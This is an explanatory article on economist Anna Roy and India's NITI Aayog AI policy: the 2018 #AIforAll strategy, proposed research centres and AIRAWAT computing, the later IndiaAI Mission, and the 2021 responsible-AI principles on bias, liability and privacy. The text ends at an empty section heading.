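# Anna Roy and India's "AI for All" strategy at NITI Aayog

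## Anna Roy, NITI Aayog and the 2018 strategy

In June 2018, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* with the slogan #AIforAll. The discussion paper covers how India could use artificial intelligence (AI) for economic growth and for social goals such as health care and schooling. Anna Roy, an economist in the Indian civil service, led the team behind it. Her teams later produced NITI Aayog's papers on responsible AI in 2021 and 2022. All of these papers are advisory and never had the force of law.

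NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India, and "aayog" is Hindi for commission. The government created NITI Aayog in 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had distributed development money among the states. NITI Aayog has no such money to distribute. It advises ministries, runs pilot projects and publishes proposals, but it cannot make law or require ministries to follow its recommendations. Any influence it has comes from its position. The prime minister chairs it, as ThePrint (2026) reported. According to Business Today's *Anurag Jain takes helm at NITI Aayog as new CEO* (2026), its chief executive steers policy frameworks, monitors national development schemes and works on coordination within India's federal system.

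### From the budget speech to a discussion paper

NITI Aayog began serious work on AI in about mid-2017, when its then chief executive, Amitabh Kant, called a meeting on what the technology might mean for India. Months of talks with academics, government departments and technology companies followed, according to a June 2018 report by FactorDaily, an Indian technology news site. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, formally gave NITI Aayog the task in the 2018–19 budget, announcing that it would develop a national programme on AI and machine learning. NITI Aayog said its mandate was to "establish the National Program on AI" and so guide research and development in new technologies. It responded with pilot projects in areas such as farming and health, a round of consultations, and the strategy.

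The strategy had no budget and no one to run it. Kant wrote in its introduction that the paper deliberately left out the details of execution and cost because those needed wider consultation first, and he offered it as an "essential pre-read". It does suggest sums for the research centres it proposes. India approved a funded national AI programme only in March 2024, and gave it to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

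### Roy's career

Roy worked in public finance and infrastructure before AI. Her official service record, the Indian Economic Service's *Ms. Anna Roy*, lists a first degree in economics from Delhi University in 1986 and a master's in 1988. She then lectured at the university and worked at TERI, an energy and environment research institute, according to *Ms. Anna Roy*, a speaker profile from SIDBI, India's development bank for small industries. In May 1992 she joined the Indian Economic Service, the corps of economists who staff the central ministries.

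Roy's first posting was three months at the former Planning Commission in late 1993. For most of the next 22 years she worked in the Ministry of Finance, with a break as a director in the Ministry of Civil Aviation from June 2007 to December 2008. Between 2009 and 2012 she was also officer on special duty to the finance minister and the finance secretary, according to a government profile, India Science and Technology's *Anna Roy*. She says in the World Economic Forum's *Anna Roy* that she has worked mainly on infrastructure, covering its financing, reform and public-private partnerships. That background makes the strategy's emphasis on such partnerships less surprising.

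Roy joined NITI Aayog as an Adviser on 1 June 2016 and held that rank when the strategy came out. She became Senior Adviser in January 2019, Adviser again in November 2020 and Senior Adviser again in July 2021. On 25 January 2024 she was promoted to Principal Economic Adviser, as NITI Aayog (2024) announced in a notification for the official gazette. The post is in the top grade of the Indian Economic Service, and by 1 January 2026 she was first on the service's seniority list.

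Her later duties extended beyond AI. The NITI Aayog newsletter *NITIसंधान* names her as Programme Director of the Research and Networking Division, which was set up in 2024. According to NITI Aayog's *Research and Networking*, the division oversees the studies that NITI Aayog commissions and its ties with other think tanks. She also runs the Women Entrepreneurship Platform, a NITI Aayog scheme for women-owned businesses, and a press release from Reliance Foundation (2026) still listed her in both roles on 23 July 2026. Her service record gives 31 August 2026 as the date she is due to retire on reaching the civil service age limit.

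### Who wrote the strategy

The strategy has no byline, though writers on Indian AI policy sometimes call Roy its principal author. Kant signs the introduction, and Roy signs the acknowledgments as "Advisor (Industry)". She credits four NITI Aayog colleagues, Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru, with valuable contributions "in writing this Report", and three more with inputs. She also thanks people and organizations outside government, including the Wadhwani Institute for AI, the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel, IBM, the industry association NASSCOM, and the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture.

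FactorDaily called Roy "instrumental in bringing out the paper", and both official profiles credit her with having led teams that produced it. "Principal author" is therefore fair if it means that she directed the work and put her name to it, but probably wrong if it means that she drafted most of the sentences, since the acknowledgments connect only the four colleagues with the writing. Claims in the strategy thus belong to NITI Aayog, and only Roy's interviews and signed pieces can show what she herself thought.

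### The case for a leading state

The strategy's argument begins with how companies were using AI by 2018, which was mainly where it was profitable. Banks used it for fraud detection, credit scoring and customer service. Manufacturers used it in robotics and quality control, and NITI Aayog cites a Boston Consulting Group study that ranked India third in the world for AI in manufacturing, with 19% of companies in the sector using it to a significant extent. A McKinsey survey found that the industries that had adopted the most AI also planned to increase their spending on it the most, so without intervention the gap between the leaders and the rest would grow.

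Health care and education were well behind in that survey. Agriculture was missing from it, and another McKinsey analysis put the potential value of AI in farming in the bottom third of 19 sectors. NITI Aayog explained the pattern using the economic concept of an externality, a benefit or cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, software that detects an epidemic early protects many people who never paid for it, so the company selling it earns less than the software is worth to society and will invest less than would be best for society. NITI Aayog concluded that in such sectors the wider benefits far exceed the returns to private investors, and the government's role becomes pivotal.

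Roy made the same case in her own name. "The maximum AI deployment has happened in sectors with commercial interest," she told FactorDaily in June 2018. Other sectors, she said, are rich in public goods and externalities, and in those "we cannot depend on private motive to deploy AI". She concluded that government had to play a bigger role.

NITI Aayog picked five sectors on this basis:

- health care, where it wanted better access and lower cost, for instance through automated diagnosis in rural areas with few doctors;
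- agriculture, with higher farm incomes and less waste as the aims, and crop advice, pest detection and price forecasts as the means;
- education, through personalised lessons and early warning of pupils likely to drop out;
- smart cities and infrastructure, to cope with fast urban growth;
- smart mobility and transportation, to reduce congestion, pollution and road deaths.

NITI Aayog thought AI would be valuable in banking, manufacturing, retail and energy, but it left them off the list because it believed private investors could fund AI there.

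Mobility is close to a textbook case, since a driver does not pay for the congestion and bad air that others suffer. Health fits less neatly, because most of the evidence in that chapter concerns scarcity and poverty. India has 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends one, and medical bills push some 63 million people into poverty every year. These are strong reasons for public spending on health, but by themselves they don't justify spending the money on AI instead of on clinics and nurses. In one of the chapter's examples, many new patients at Tata Memorial Hospital, a cancer hospital in Mumbai, came from northern and eastern states, travelling more than 1,800 kilometres on average. Software that reads scans near home might find their tumours sooner, but they would still need somewhere to be treated.

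NITI Aayog suggested that the McKinsey estimate for agriculture might explain why private companies stayed away, and that may be right. The estimate could equally mean that AI would help farmers less than irrigation or storage would. Pilot projects could help decide between these readings, but NITI Aayog's own pilots in farming and health were still running when the strategy appeared.

### Why start late, and for whom

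Kant's introduction to NITI Aayog's strategy concedes that India was some distance from consistently producing pioneering AI, and proposes to use the "late-movers' advantage". Others would bear the cost of inventing the technology, and India would adapt it to its own needs while building up its research base for the longer run.

This is in tension with a warning elsewhere in the strategy that countries that waited a few years to lay their foundations would probably never match the pace of the rest. Both claims can hold if coming late is an advantage in inventing AI but a handicap in learning to use it. That reading also fits what NITI Aayog called "AI + X", which means adding AI to an existing task such as sowing seed or driving. A country can do that with imported methods, but it also needs local data and people who understand both the task and the tools. NITI Aayog found that India was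 short of such data and people.

The other half of the plan was for India to become the "garage" for developing economies other than China, a group NITI Aayog put at 40% of the world or more. A tool for early diagnosis of tuberculosis could be refined in India and then used in South East Asia or Africa, as could educational software that handled India's many languages. Indian IT companies, which had long served clients abroad, would take the products to those markets.

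The commercial half of this is plausible, but the technical half depends on how alike the countries are, and NITI Aayog said the tools could "easily" be transferred. A diagnostic model that works on Indian patients can fail on others if the scanners, the strains of disease or the mix of other illnesses differ, and each health ministry would want its own trial. NITI Aayog did acknowledge that farming tools would need adjusting to local climates. The tuberculosis tool was hypothetical, so the garage began as a hope for future exports.

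Roy's second interview of 2018 is weaker evidence of her views than it first appears. Michu (2018), in *Niti Aayog Aims At 'AI For All'*, quotes her as asking, "The world is certainly looking at AI, but does India need it?" Five months earlier, FactorDaily had printed nearly the same question as a recurring one at NITI Aayog's meetings, without attributing it to Roy, and the two articles share other passages almost word for word. The November article adds her account of NITI Aayog's role, which is modest and matches its actual powers. She said its core focus was to help devise ways of putting new technologies into practice, spread what worked, find money for pilots in the states and establish centres of excellence.

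### What stood in the way

NITI Aayog named five barriers. The first was a lack of broad expertise in AI research and its application. A 2018 survey of LinkedIn profiles had found that only 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates were in India, and leading researchers told NITI Aayog that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious work in the field. The second was the lack of a system through which developers could get usable datasets. The third was high costs and low awareness among possible users. The fourth was weak privacy and security, including the absence of formal rules on anonymising personal data. The fifth was a lack of collaboration in both developing and applying AI.

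To address the listed problems of skills and cost, NITI Aayog proposed new research centres and a shared computing platform. For data, it proposed a National AI Marketplace where buyers could find raw data, labelled data and finished models, and where trading would establish their value. It also hoped that labelling data would give work to people who lost their jobs to automation. For privacy, it recommended a data protection framework, but as a think tank it relied on Parliament and the ministries to make one binding.

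### The growth forecast

The strategy's economic case depends on a forecast from Accenture's report *Rewire for Growth* that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. NITI Aayog says the extra growth would come from automation of complex physical tasks, tools that make workers and capital more productive, and innovations that spread from one industry to the next. The strategy does not give Accenture's baseline growth rate or how quickly Accenture assumed Indian companies would adopt AI.

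Even the meaning of the figure is uncertain, because the strategy's wording fits two readings. If growth ran 1.3 points higher in every year from 2018 to 2035, the economy would end up a little under a quarter larger than it would have been without AI. If the boost rose steadily from zero to 1.3 points in 2035, the gain would be about a tenth.

Accenture, which supplied the 1.3-point estimate, sells advice on AI to companies and governments, so it had an interest in a high number. It also helped produce the strategy. Roy's acknowledgments thank it twice, the second time for a "special contribution" to producing the report. Several of the diagrams that explain AI are Accenture's, as is the material on what India could learn from other countries' research policy. Accenture's involvement doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the strategy includes no independent estimate for India to compare it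 with.

Accenture's forecast has nine years left to run, and India's growth figures alone are not enough to test it, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. A fair test would compare the productivity of Indian companies that adopted AI with that of similar companies that did not. In 2018 NITI Aayog described AI as limited to the tasks it had been specifically trained for, but a single language model can now write software, translate and tutor. Accenture's figure could prove too low if Indian companies adopt such models quickly, or too high if they are slow to do so or if most of the profit goes to foreign suppliers.

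## Research centres and shared computing proposed in 2018, and what was built

NITI Aayog wanted new institutes and a shared computer because it thought Indian AI research was weak. The LinkedIn survey had found 386 researchers with doctorates in India, which ranked tenth in the world. India published the fifth-largest number of AI papers from 2010 to 2016, but NITI Aayog reported that it came only nineteenth by h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a country's work. A country has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each.

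The h-index probably understates the strength of India's AI research. Papers take years to gather citations, and many of India's were new because its annual output had grown tenfold in a decade, from 331 papers in 2006 to 3,301 in 2016. The figures on who published are stronger evidence of weakness. Fifteen institutes produced more than 42% of India's AI papers between 2001 and 2016, although the country had over 750 universities. Companies produced only 14%, and about 70% of that came from the Indian subsidiaries of foreign firms.

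Research output has since grown a great deal. The Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026) cites a Georgetown University count of 262,404 AI-related articles from India between 2015 and 2025. The count does not measure the articles' quality, which was NITI Aayog's main complaint.

### Two kinds of centre

A government project report on "cyber-physical systems", which join software to machinery, had already proposed four types of research institute, each handling one stage of the work from basic research to commercialisation. NITI Aayog wanted something simpler and merged the four into two. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research and integrate the results into working technology. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would use the COREs' new techniques to develop and commercialise applications for the five priority sectors.

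NITI Aayog wanted to set up the COREs at places that already did good research, such as the Indian Institute of Science and the leading Indian Institutes of Technology. An institute would apply by showing that it had the faculty and a workable plan. Each CORE might receive INR 50–100 crore (a crore is ten million), including money for large projects. Some of the funding could pay for international salaries to attract senior researchers, especially Indians working abroad. These researchers' doctoral students would later become faculty. The strategy's research chapter does not name the body that would judge the applications.

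Under the plan for ICTAIs, the government would provide the initial funding for a non-profit body, "ICTAI Inc.", but most of its managers would come from the private sector. ICTAI Inc. would choose which ICTAIs to fund and oversee their progress. Each ICTAI would have its own board and chief executive, and one corporate partner chosen by competition. The government and companies would together provide seed funding of INR 200–500 crore per ICTAI over five years, preferably with the companies taking a share of ownership. Companies would also get access to training data and computing, and could count their spending towards corporate social responsibility.

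Private managers might well have moved faster than a ministry, but they would also have decided which companies received public money and data, and the research chapter has no rules on conflicts of interest. More fundamentally, it is not obvious that many companies would have bought shares in such a centre. NITI Aayog had picked the five sectors because private investors found too little profit in them, though the data and publicity might have attracted some companies anyway.

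### Moonshots, a "CERN for AI" and a marketplace

ICTAI Inc. would also run "moonshot" projects in the style of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams of outside specialists would work for a fixed term under a strong project leader, and the ICTAIs could close failing projects without asking the government. NITI Aayog's examples of moonshots were language technology for Indian languages and a bank of medical images for detecting cancer early.

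NITI Aayog took the idea of a "CERN for AI" from the psychologist Gary Marcus. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which many countries fund and whose results are public. NITI Aayog proposed that India bring governments and large technology companies together to fund a similar institute, with no single site, to work on shared problems such as explaining the decisions of AI models and anonymising data. But CERN's members pool their money largely because its machines cost more than one country can afford, and NITI Aayog's version had no comparable machine for members to fund together. Nothing like the institute appears in the government's 2026 accounts of its AI programme.

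The National AI Marketplace had to deal with the fact that any buyer of data can resell it, since a copy is worth as much as the original. NITI Aayog suggested tracing ownership with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. A diagnostic clinic could then sell its scans, with patients' consent, instead of hiring AI experts to make use of them. A ledger can record authorised sales, but it can't prevent a buyer from privately passing on the file.

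India's nearest equivalent today is the IndiaAI Dataset Platform. NeGD's *AI for All*, a blog post by a staff member at the IT ministry's e-governance division, says the platform offers access to high-quality, non-personal datasets, and does not mention trading or prices. The post credits the 2018 strategy with laying the foundation of India's AI governance, but its disclaimer says the views are the author's own. The post is evidence only that the platform resembles what was proposed in 2018.

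### AIRAWAT on paper

The centres would share a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT, using the National Knowledge Network, a high-speed link between Indian research institutions. The 2018 strategy describes the platform in a box credited to the chip maker Nvidia, which stood to sell the chips. The proposed capacity is 100 "AI petaflops". A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and AI petaflops count the fast, low-precision arithmetic that is good enough for neural networks. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, was the keynote speaker at a NITI Aayog lecture on "AI for All" in October 2018, according to *CORE to focus on AI research* (2018).

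NITI Aayog followed up with *AIRAWAT*, a detailed plan by Singh and Mahindru that the government portal IndiaAI dates to January 2020. Roy signed the introduction, so its argument can be attributed to her. She compared AIRAWAT with the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the state-backed system on which private companies had built India's popular payment apps. In both cases the state would build the infrastructure and leave the innovation to others. The comparison is imperfect because UPI can carry one more payment at almost no cost, while computing time used by one team is unavailable to others and has to be rationed. The plan assigned the rationing to a task force drawn from several ministries, which would approve large projects and set prices for users outside research.

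Singh and Mahindru wanted one central machine, AIRAWAT, funded by the government and hosted by an academic institution. They argued that many small facilities would duplicate costs, and that commercial clouds raised worries about data sharing and unpredictable bills. They expected AIRAWAT to be running within six months of financial approval. They gave no cost estimate and left the price to open bidding.

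They overstated what the machine could do. They wrote that more than 100 petaflops would put India "at par with the likes of Europe and Japan" and exceed its 20 largest supercomputers combined. But their appendix lists ABCI, a single Japanese machine, at 550 petaflops for AI work and 37 in double precision, the stricter arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use. At ABCI's ratio, 100 AI petaflops would be about 7 in double precision, while India's five fastest machines already had a combined theoretical peak of about 10. The comparison with India's existing machines is fairer for AI work alone, since they were not designed for it.

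### What the centres would have cost

The strategy has no overall budget, but it suggests a funding range for each centre, which allows a rough estimate of the total cost. The first row below assumes one ICTAI for each priority sector and, for illustration, ten COREs. The second uses the numbers of centres in NITI Aayog's 2019 request for funds.

| Plan | ICTAIs (INR crore) | COREs (INR crore) | Total (INR crore) |
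|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ICTAIs, 10 COREs | 1,000–2,500 | 500–1,000 | 1,500–3,500 |
| 20 ICTAIs, 5 COREs | 4,000–10,000 | 250–500 | 4,250–10,500 |

The smaller plan would have cost 14% to 34% of the budget of the later IndiaAI Mission, which Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts at INR 10,372 crore. Neither total includes AIRAWAT or the moonshots, and the strategy does not make clear whether the seed money for ICTAIs also covers buildings and computers. However, companies would have paid part of the cost.

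The news site Entrackr reported that NITI Aayog asked for INR 7,500 crore in 2019 to build AIRAWAT, five COREs and 20 ICTAIs. That amount is consistent with the estimate for the larger plan and is almost three quarters of what the IndiaAI Mission later received.

### The dispute with the IT ministry

In 2018 NITI Aayog's Amitabh Kant said a task force would carry out the proposals quickly. Instead, NITI Aayog and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) spent much of 2019 arguing over who should run the programme. MeitY repeatedly opposed NITI Aayog's role and sent the finance ministry its own INR 400 crore proposal, according to Electronics B2B. A NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", Entrackr reported.

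NITI Aayog seemed to be winning at first. Analytics India Magazine reported that the finance ministry's expenditure committee had cleared INR 7,000 crore up to 2024–25, and that an official had told a newspaper NITI Aayog would probably be in charge. The plan still needed cabinet approval. Hunt (2019) reports in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* that the government then formed a committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to remove the overlap. Its members included Kant and the top civil servants from MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology.

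MeitY won the dispute. In 2020 government sources told the Economic Times that the ministry would implement the programme and NITI Aayog would help with planning (reposted by Communications Today as *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*). The dispute helps explain why little happened in 2019, but it can't by itself explain why the funded mission arrived only in March 2024.

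The centres had made little progress by December 2019, when members of parliament asked about the strategy's implementation and the status of the AI centre of excellence. In its answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Ministry of Planning named no centre that had opened and said the government was still finalising the details. It did not mention the pilot ICTAI that NITI Aayog had announced with Intel and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in 2018.

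According to the same answer, the AI part of the science department's mission on cyber-physical systems would follow the 2018 strategy. This is written evidence of an intended direct link, though it is slightly circular because NITI Aayog had taken its two types of centre from that mission's four-part plan.

### The AIRAWAT machine

Of the strategy's proposals, AIRAWAT can be traced most clearly to a later project. Digital India's official page on the trial version, *POC for AI Research Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination (AIRAWAT)*, keeps the name and lists COREs and ICTAIs among the intended users, but does not identify any that had opened.

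The trial machine has a capacity of 200 AI petaflops, twice what was proposed in 2018. Engineers joined it to an existing machine of 210 AI petaflops, and the pair ranked 75th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to a government answer in the upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). OpenGov Asia reported a double-precision peak of 13 petaflops and a MeitY plan to expand AIRAWAT to 1,000 AI petaflops.

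In August 2026 the government told Parliament that it had ordered a system of about 1,100 petaflops for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A large, central, publicly owned machine is close to what NITI Aayog wanted, and this one is close in size to MeitY's target for AIRAWAT, but ANI's report does not link it to AIRAWAT.

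### The IndiaAI Mission's processors and centres

Private companies supply most of the computing under the IndiaAI Mission, and approved users get time on it at subsidised rates. India had acquired 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Business Standard counted 14 successful bidders in October 2026, while ANI had given 15 providers in August. After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest price was about INR 115 per GPU hour. The mission shares AIRAWAT's aim of cheap computing for researchers and start-ups, but it relies on scattered commercial suppliers, close to the arrangement Singh and Mahindru had argued against.

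The mission now has trouble finding enough users. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. ANI reported that the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, or about ten days' use of all 38,000 GPUs. That total understates demand if it leaves out the developers of large models, whom the government counted separately. Some of the GPUs may also not have been installed yet, which would mean less spare capacity.

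The government still plans to add 10,000 GPUs. To keep the suppliers profitable, it will let them sell computing abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance, so taxpayers would bear the cost of idle chips. If it bought every hour at INR 115, the bill would be about INR 5,000 crore, nearly half the mission's budget. The actual bill depends heavily on the chip model, since one official gave prices of INR 57 an hour for one and INR 168 for another.

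The weak demand suggests that subsidised chips do not help much where too few people can use them, although slow approvals or poor awareness could also explain the low demand.

The government has also approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states and union territories and started work on 22 of them, ANI reported. That is more than twice the 25 centres in NITI Aayog's 2019 plan. ANI's report does not call them COREs or ICTAIs, or mention a body like ICTAI Inc., so these centres, too, resemble the plan but have no visible link to it. The 20 AI model projects that the mission supports also resemble NITI Aayog's proposals without a visible link. They include BharatGen's multilingual models, which come close to NITI Aayog's moonshot for Indian languages, but the developers keep the intellectual property.

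## Ethics, liability and general AI in the 2018 strategy and the 2021 principles

NITI Aayog's ideas on ethics needed far less money than its research centres, and Roy's teams went on developing them after MeitY had won control of the AI programme. The ideas began in the 2018 strategy's chapter on ethics, privacy and security, which opens by noting that officials, judges and regulators have biases too, and that an algorithm able to weigh more information than a person can might decide more fairly. NITI Aayog still wanted "much higher standards" of privacy and protection for AI tools. The chapter gives no reason for this, but NITI Aayog's 2021 paper gives a good one: a biased system can repeat the same mistake across a whole population, far beyond the cases that one biased official handles.

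### Bias, explanations and privacy

NITI Aayog rejected many developers' assumption that decisions based on data were neutral, because data can contain the prejudices of the past. It proposed finding the biases in each application, measuring their effects and reducing them, until researchers learned how to make the data or the systems neutral. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, objected that fairness has several definitions and that building a system often means choosing one. If more men than women in a district can afford to repay a loan, a lender that judges every applicant correctly will approve more men. That is fair by one definition and unfair by another, and better research will not remove the need to choose between them.

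Many AI systems are also "black boxes": their developers know the inputs and outputs but little about what happens in between. NITI Aayog wanted such systems to give explanations that clients could follow. It did not ask companies to publish their code, since few clients could read it, and it warned that people who knew which factors counted might game the system. The Centre for Internet and Society replied that explanations were not enough and that source code should be available in some circumstances. An explanation helps a patient who wants a reason for a diagnosis, but a court that doubts the reason may have to examine the system.

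For privacy, NITI Aayog recommended seven measures:

- a data protection law;
- extra rules for particular sectors;
- regular comparison of Indian law with foreign law, such as the European Union's;
- use of international engineering standards;
- self-regulation, with companies assessing their own privacy risks;
- research on techniques that protect privacy;
- public education, including lessons in schools.

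The research would cover differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they hardly depend on any one person's data. Formally, if two datasets differ only in one person's record, no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. This protects people when an organisation publishes statistics, but it doesn't stop a company from collecting too much data. The Centre for Internet and Society also noted that the chapter included nothing on remedies for people whose privacy a company had violated.

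Each CORE and ICTAI would have an ethics council, and the councils would together set standard practices and monitor compliance. NITI Aayog suggested OpenAI's charter as a model. The charter describes how OpenAI intends to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity, so it is an odd guide for institutes working on crop advice or reading scans. The councils would also sit inside the institutes they monitored, and the strategy does not give them power to stop a project.

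Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, were harsher about the whole chapter. They wrote that the strategy mentioned ethics without engaging meaningfully with fundamental rights, fairness, inclusion or the limits of data-driven decisions. They were correct about rights, which hardly appear apart from privacy, but they gave the passage on bias too little credit. They also complained that the private sector had heavy influence and that academics and civil society groups were rarely, if ever, invited. Roy's acknowledgments support the complaint about civil society better than the one about academics, since she thanked a professor at MIT.

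### Who pays for harm

NITI Aayog wanted investigators of AI accidents to find out which component had failed and how to prevent a repeat, as they do in aviation, instead of concentrating on who should pay. It then offered "one possible framework" of four rules about who should pay:

- Developers would be liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the alternative, they would pay for harm their product caused however careful they had been.
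- Safe harbours would limit or remove the liability of developers that had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve their product.
- Each party at fault would pay only its own share of the damages, especially where someone had used the AI in an unexpected or prohibited way.
- Nobody could sue over speculative damage or fear of future damage. There would have to be actual harm.

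The third rule matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose a hospital's AI software misreads a scan and the patient loses INR 10 lakh (one million rupees). A court finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%, but the developer is insolvent. Under NITI Aayog's proportionate rule, the hospital pays 4 lakh and the patient bears the other 6 lakh. Under joint and several liability, the patient can make the hospital pay all 10 lakh, and the hospital is left with a worthless claim for 6 lakh against the developer. The hospital chose the developer and could have required it to carry insurance, whereas the patient had no say.

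There is a reasonable case for the scheme. A small company can't foresee everything a hospital will do with its software, and it might stay out of the market if one customer's misuse could ruin it. Private investors already found too little profit in NITI Aayog's priority sectors, so heavy liability could have kept out the few interested companies. A safe harbour also gives developers a reason to test their products and keep records.

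The main problem is that an injured patient would have to prove that the developer was careless. By NITI Aayog's own account, even developers often don't know how their systems reach a result, and the developer holds whatever records exist. The safe harbour could make this worse. The negligence rule already protects careful developers, so a safe harbour adds protection only if it requires less than reasonable care or replaces a judge's view of what was reasonable with a checklist. The Centre for Internet and Society argued that India should develop testing standards for critical uses such as health care and autonomous transport before discussing safe harbours. It also wanted compulsory kill switches on AI systems that move, and a human in the loop wherever safety or human rights were at serious risk.

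Aviation doesn't support the scheme as well as NITI Aayog suggested. On international flights, the Montreal Convention, which India joined in 2009, requires airlines to compensate injured passengers up to a fixed limit without proof of negligence. Investigators can therefore learn from accidents under a fairly strict liability rule. A better version of the scheme might have kept the negligence test but required the developer to prove it had taken care.

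### The 2020 draft and its critics

The Centre for Internet and Society had also criticised NITI Aayog for publishing the 2018 strategy without asking for public comments. NITI Aayog's next document, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), was a set of slides for an expert meeting on 21 July 2020 and included a request for comments by 20 August, preferably sent to Roy's official email address. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, reported that NITI Aayog later extended the deadline to 28 August. The slides carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's views.

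The slides introduced the idea of deriving AI principles from the Indian Constitution. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, in *Comments on the Working Document*, the Centre for Internet and Society's response of August 2020, called this an important contribution and the first of its kind in an Indian policy document. Their criticisms were more detailed, and several appear to have had an effect. The final version, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (2021), came out in February 2021 as Part 1 of a two-part approach, and its wording differs from the slides in three places that they had raised:

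- The slides based the principles on the aim that people use AI beneficially. Mohandas and her co-authors wanted systems designed to enable fundamental rights, and Part 1 adopts that aim in almost the same words.
- The slides asked whether "users" could understand a decision. The three authors pointed out that the user of a policing tool is the police officer, not the suspect. Part 1 refers to "relevant stakeholders" and includes the people whom a decision affects.
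- They said that many people could not use a digital complaints system. Part 1 calls for complaints procedures that everyone can afford and use.

Other respondents may have made the same points, so the match is suggestive and not proof.

Mohandas and colleagues' strongest proposal, which NITI Aayog did not adopt, was that the government consider a moratorium on AI wherever the potential for harm was high and nobody could yet predict the effects, including in policing and the courts. They also wanted contracts with private developers to specify who was liable, how often audits would occur and when the developer might have to reveal its source code. Part 1's self-assessment guide covers some of this, such as using procurement documents to assign responsibility for errors, but its use is voluntary. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Going beyond hashtags*, a response to a companion draft on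 enforcement, likewise asked for robust regulation of the private sector and restrictions on some uses.

Roy signed the acknowledgments of Part 1, as she had those of the strategy. She credited Rohit Satish and Tanay Mahindru with contributing to the writing, named the World Economic Forum as "Knowledge partner", and acknowledged legal inputs "enabled by Microsoft". Microsoft was a questionable choice, because the principles were meant to guide companies like it.

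### Seven risks from systems and two for society

Part 1 separates the risks to people who deal with a particular AI system from the wider effects of AI on society. It calls the risks "considerations" and gives at least one example for each of the seven in the first group.

| System consideration | Example in Part 1 |
|---|---|
| Unreliable results in new settings | An image classifier told wolves from huskies by the background |
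| Decisions nobody can explain | Doctors assumed IBM's cancer adviser, Watson, was wrong whenever it disagreed with them |
| Bias | Amazon's experimental recruitment tool preferred men |
| Wrongful exclusion from benefits | Software looks for fraud in India's public health insurance scheme |
| Unclear responsibility | A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
| Loss of privacy | Clearview AI built facial recognition from over three billion images taken from social media |
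| Attacks on the system | Slight noise added to a picture of a panda made a classifier report a gibbon |

The husky example shows why a good test score can mislead. Developers usually test a model on data held back from the same collection. If most wolves in the collection appear against one kind of background, a model that classifies by background alone will do well on the test and fail elsewhere.

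Exclusion from benefits is the most distinctively Indian of the seven because of the size of the country's welfare schemes. Suppose a scheme has 100 million claimants, of whom 2% are dishonest, and its software catches 90% of the dishonest claimants and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The software classifies 98.8% of all claimants correctly, but it flags 980,000 honest people along with 1.8 million dishonest ones, so more than a third of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If a flag automatically stopped payment, nearly a million people would lose benefits they were entitled to.

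The health insurance scheme, PM-JAY, avoids the worst of this. When the software flags a case, a state anti-fraud unit investigates, which delays the hospital's payment but not the patient's treatment. The National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, reserved 8% of the marks in its tender for bidders' ability to learn from false alarms and handle errors, and it linked part of the vendor's pay to the share of flags that proved correct. But it also set a minimum number and value of frauds for the software to find, which could encourage more flags if fraud is rare. NITI Aayog presents the arrangement as a good example but gives no measured error rate, so the example is evidence only of careful design.

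In discussing responsibility, NITI Aayog described how an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the drivers. Under the 2018 scheme, Herzberg's family would have had to collect a share from each company if separate companies had supplied the car, the software and the driver. Part 1 doesn't repeat that scheme. Its first principle calls for compensation arrangements for "any unintended or unexpected harm", which is closer to strict liability, though NITI Aayog did not say who should pay.

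The two considerations for society are psychological profiling and jobs. Part 1's example of profiling is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to target campaign messages. About 270,000 people installed the app that collected the data, but it also collected data on their friends, affecting up to 87 million people, including 562,455 in India. The 2020 slides also mentioned Myanmar, where hate speech on online platforms contributed to ethnic violence. Part 1 omits this more serious case.

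The discussion of jobs is brief. NITI Aayog recommended studying the effects of automation more rigorously, offering lifelong training and protecting people in new kinds of work, such as gig workers. Mohandas and her co-authors had asked it to consider women in particular, since few of them have formal jobs and a larger proportion of those who do could lose them to automation, but Part 1 does not discuss this.

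### Constitutional morality and the seven principles

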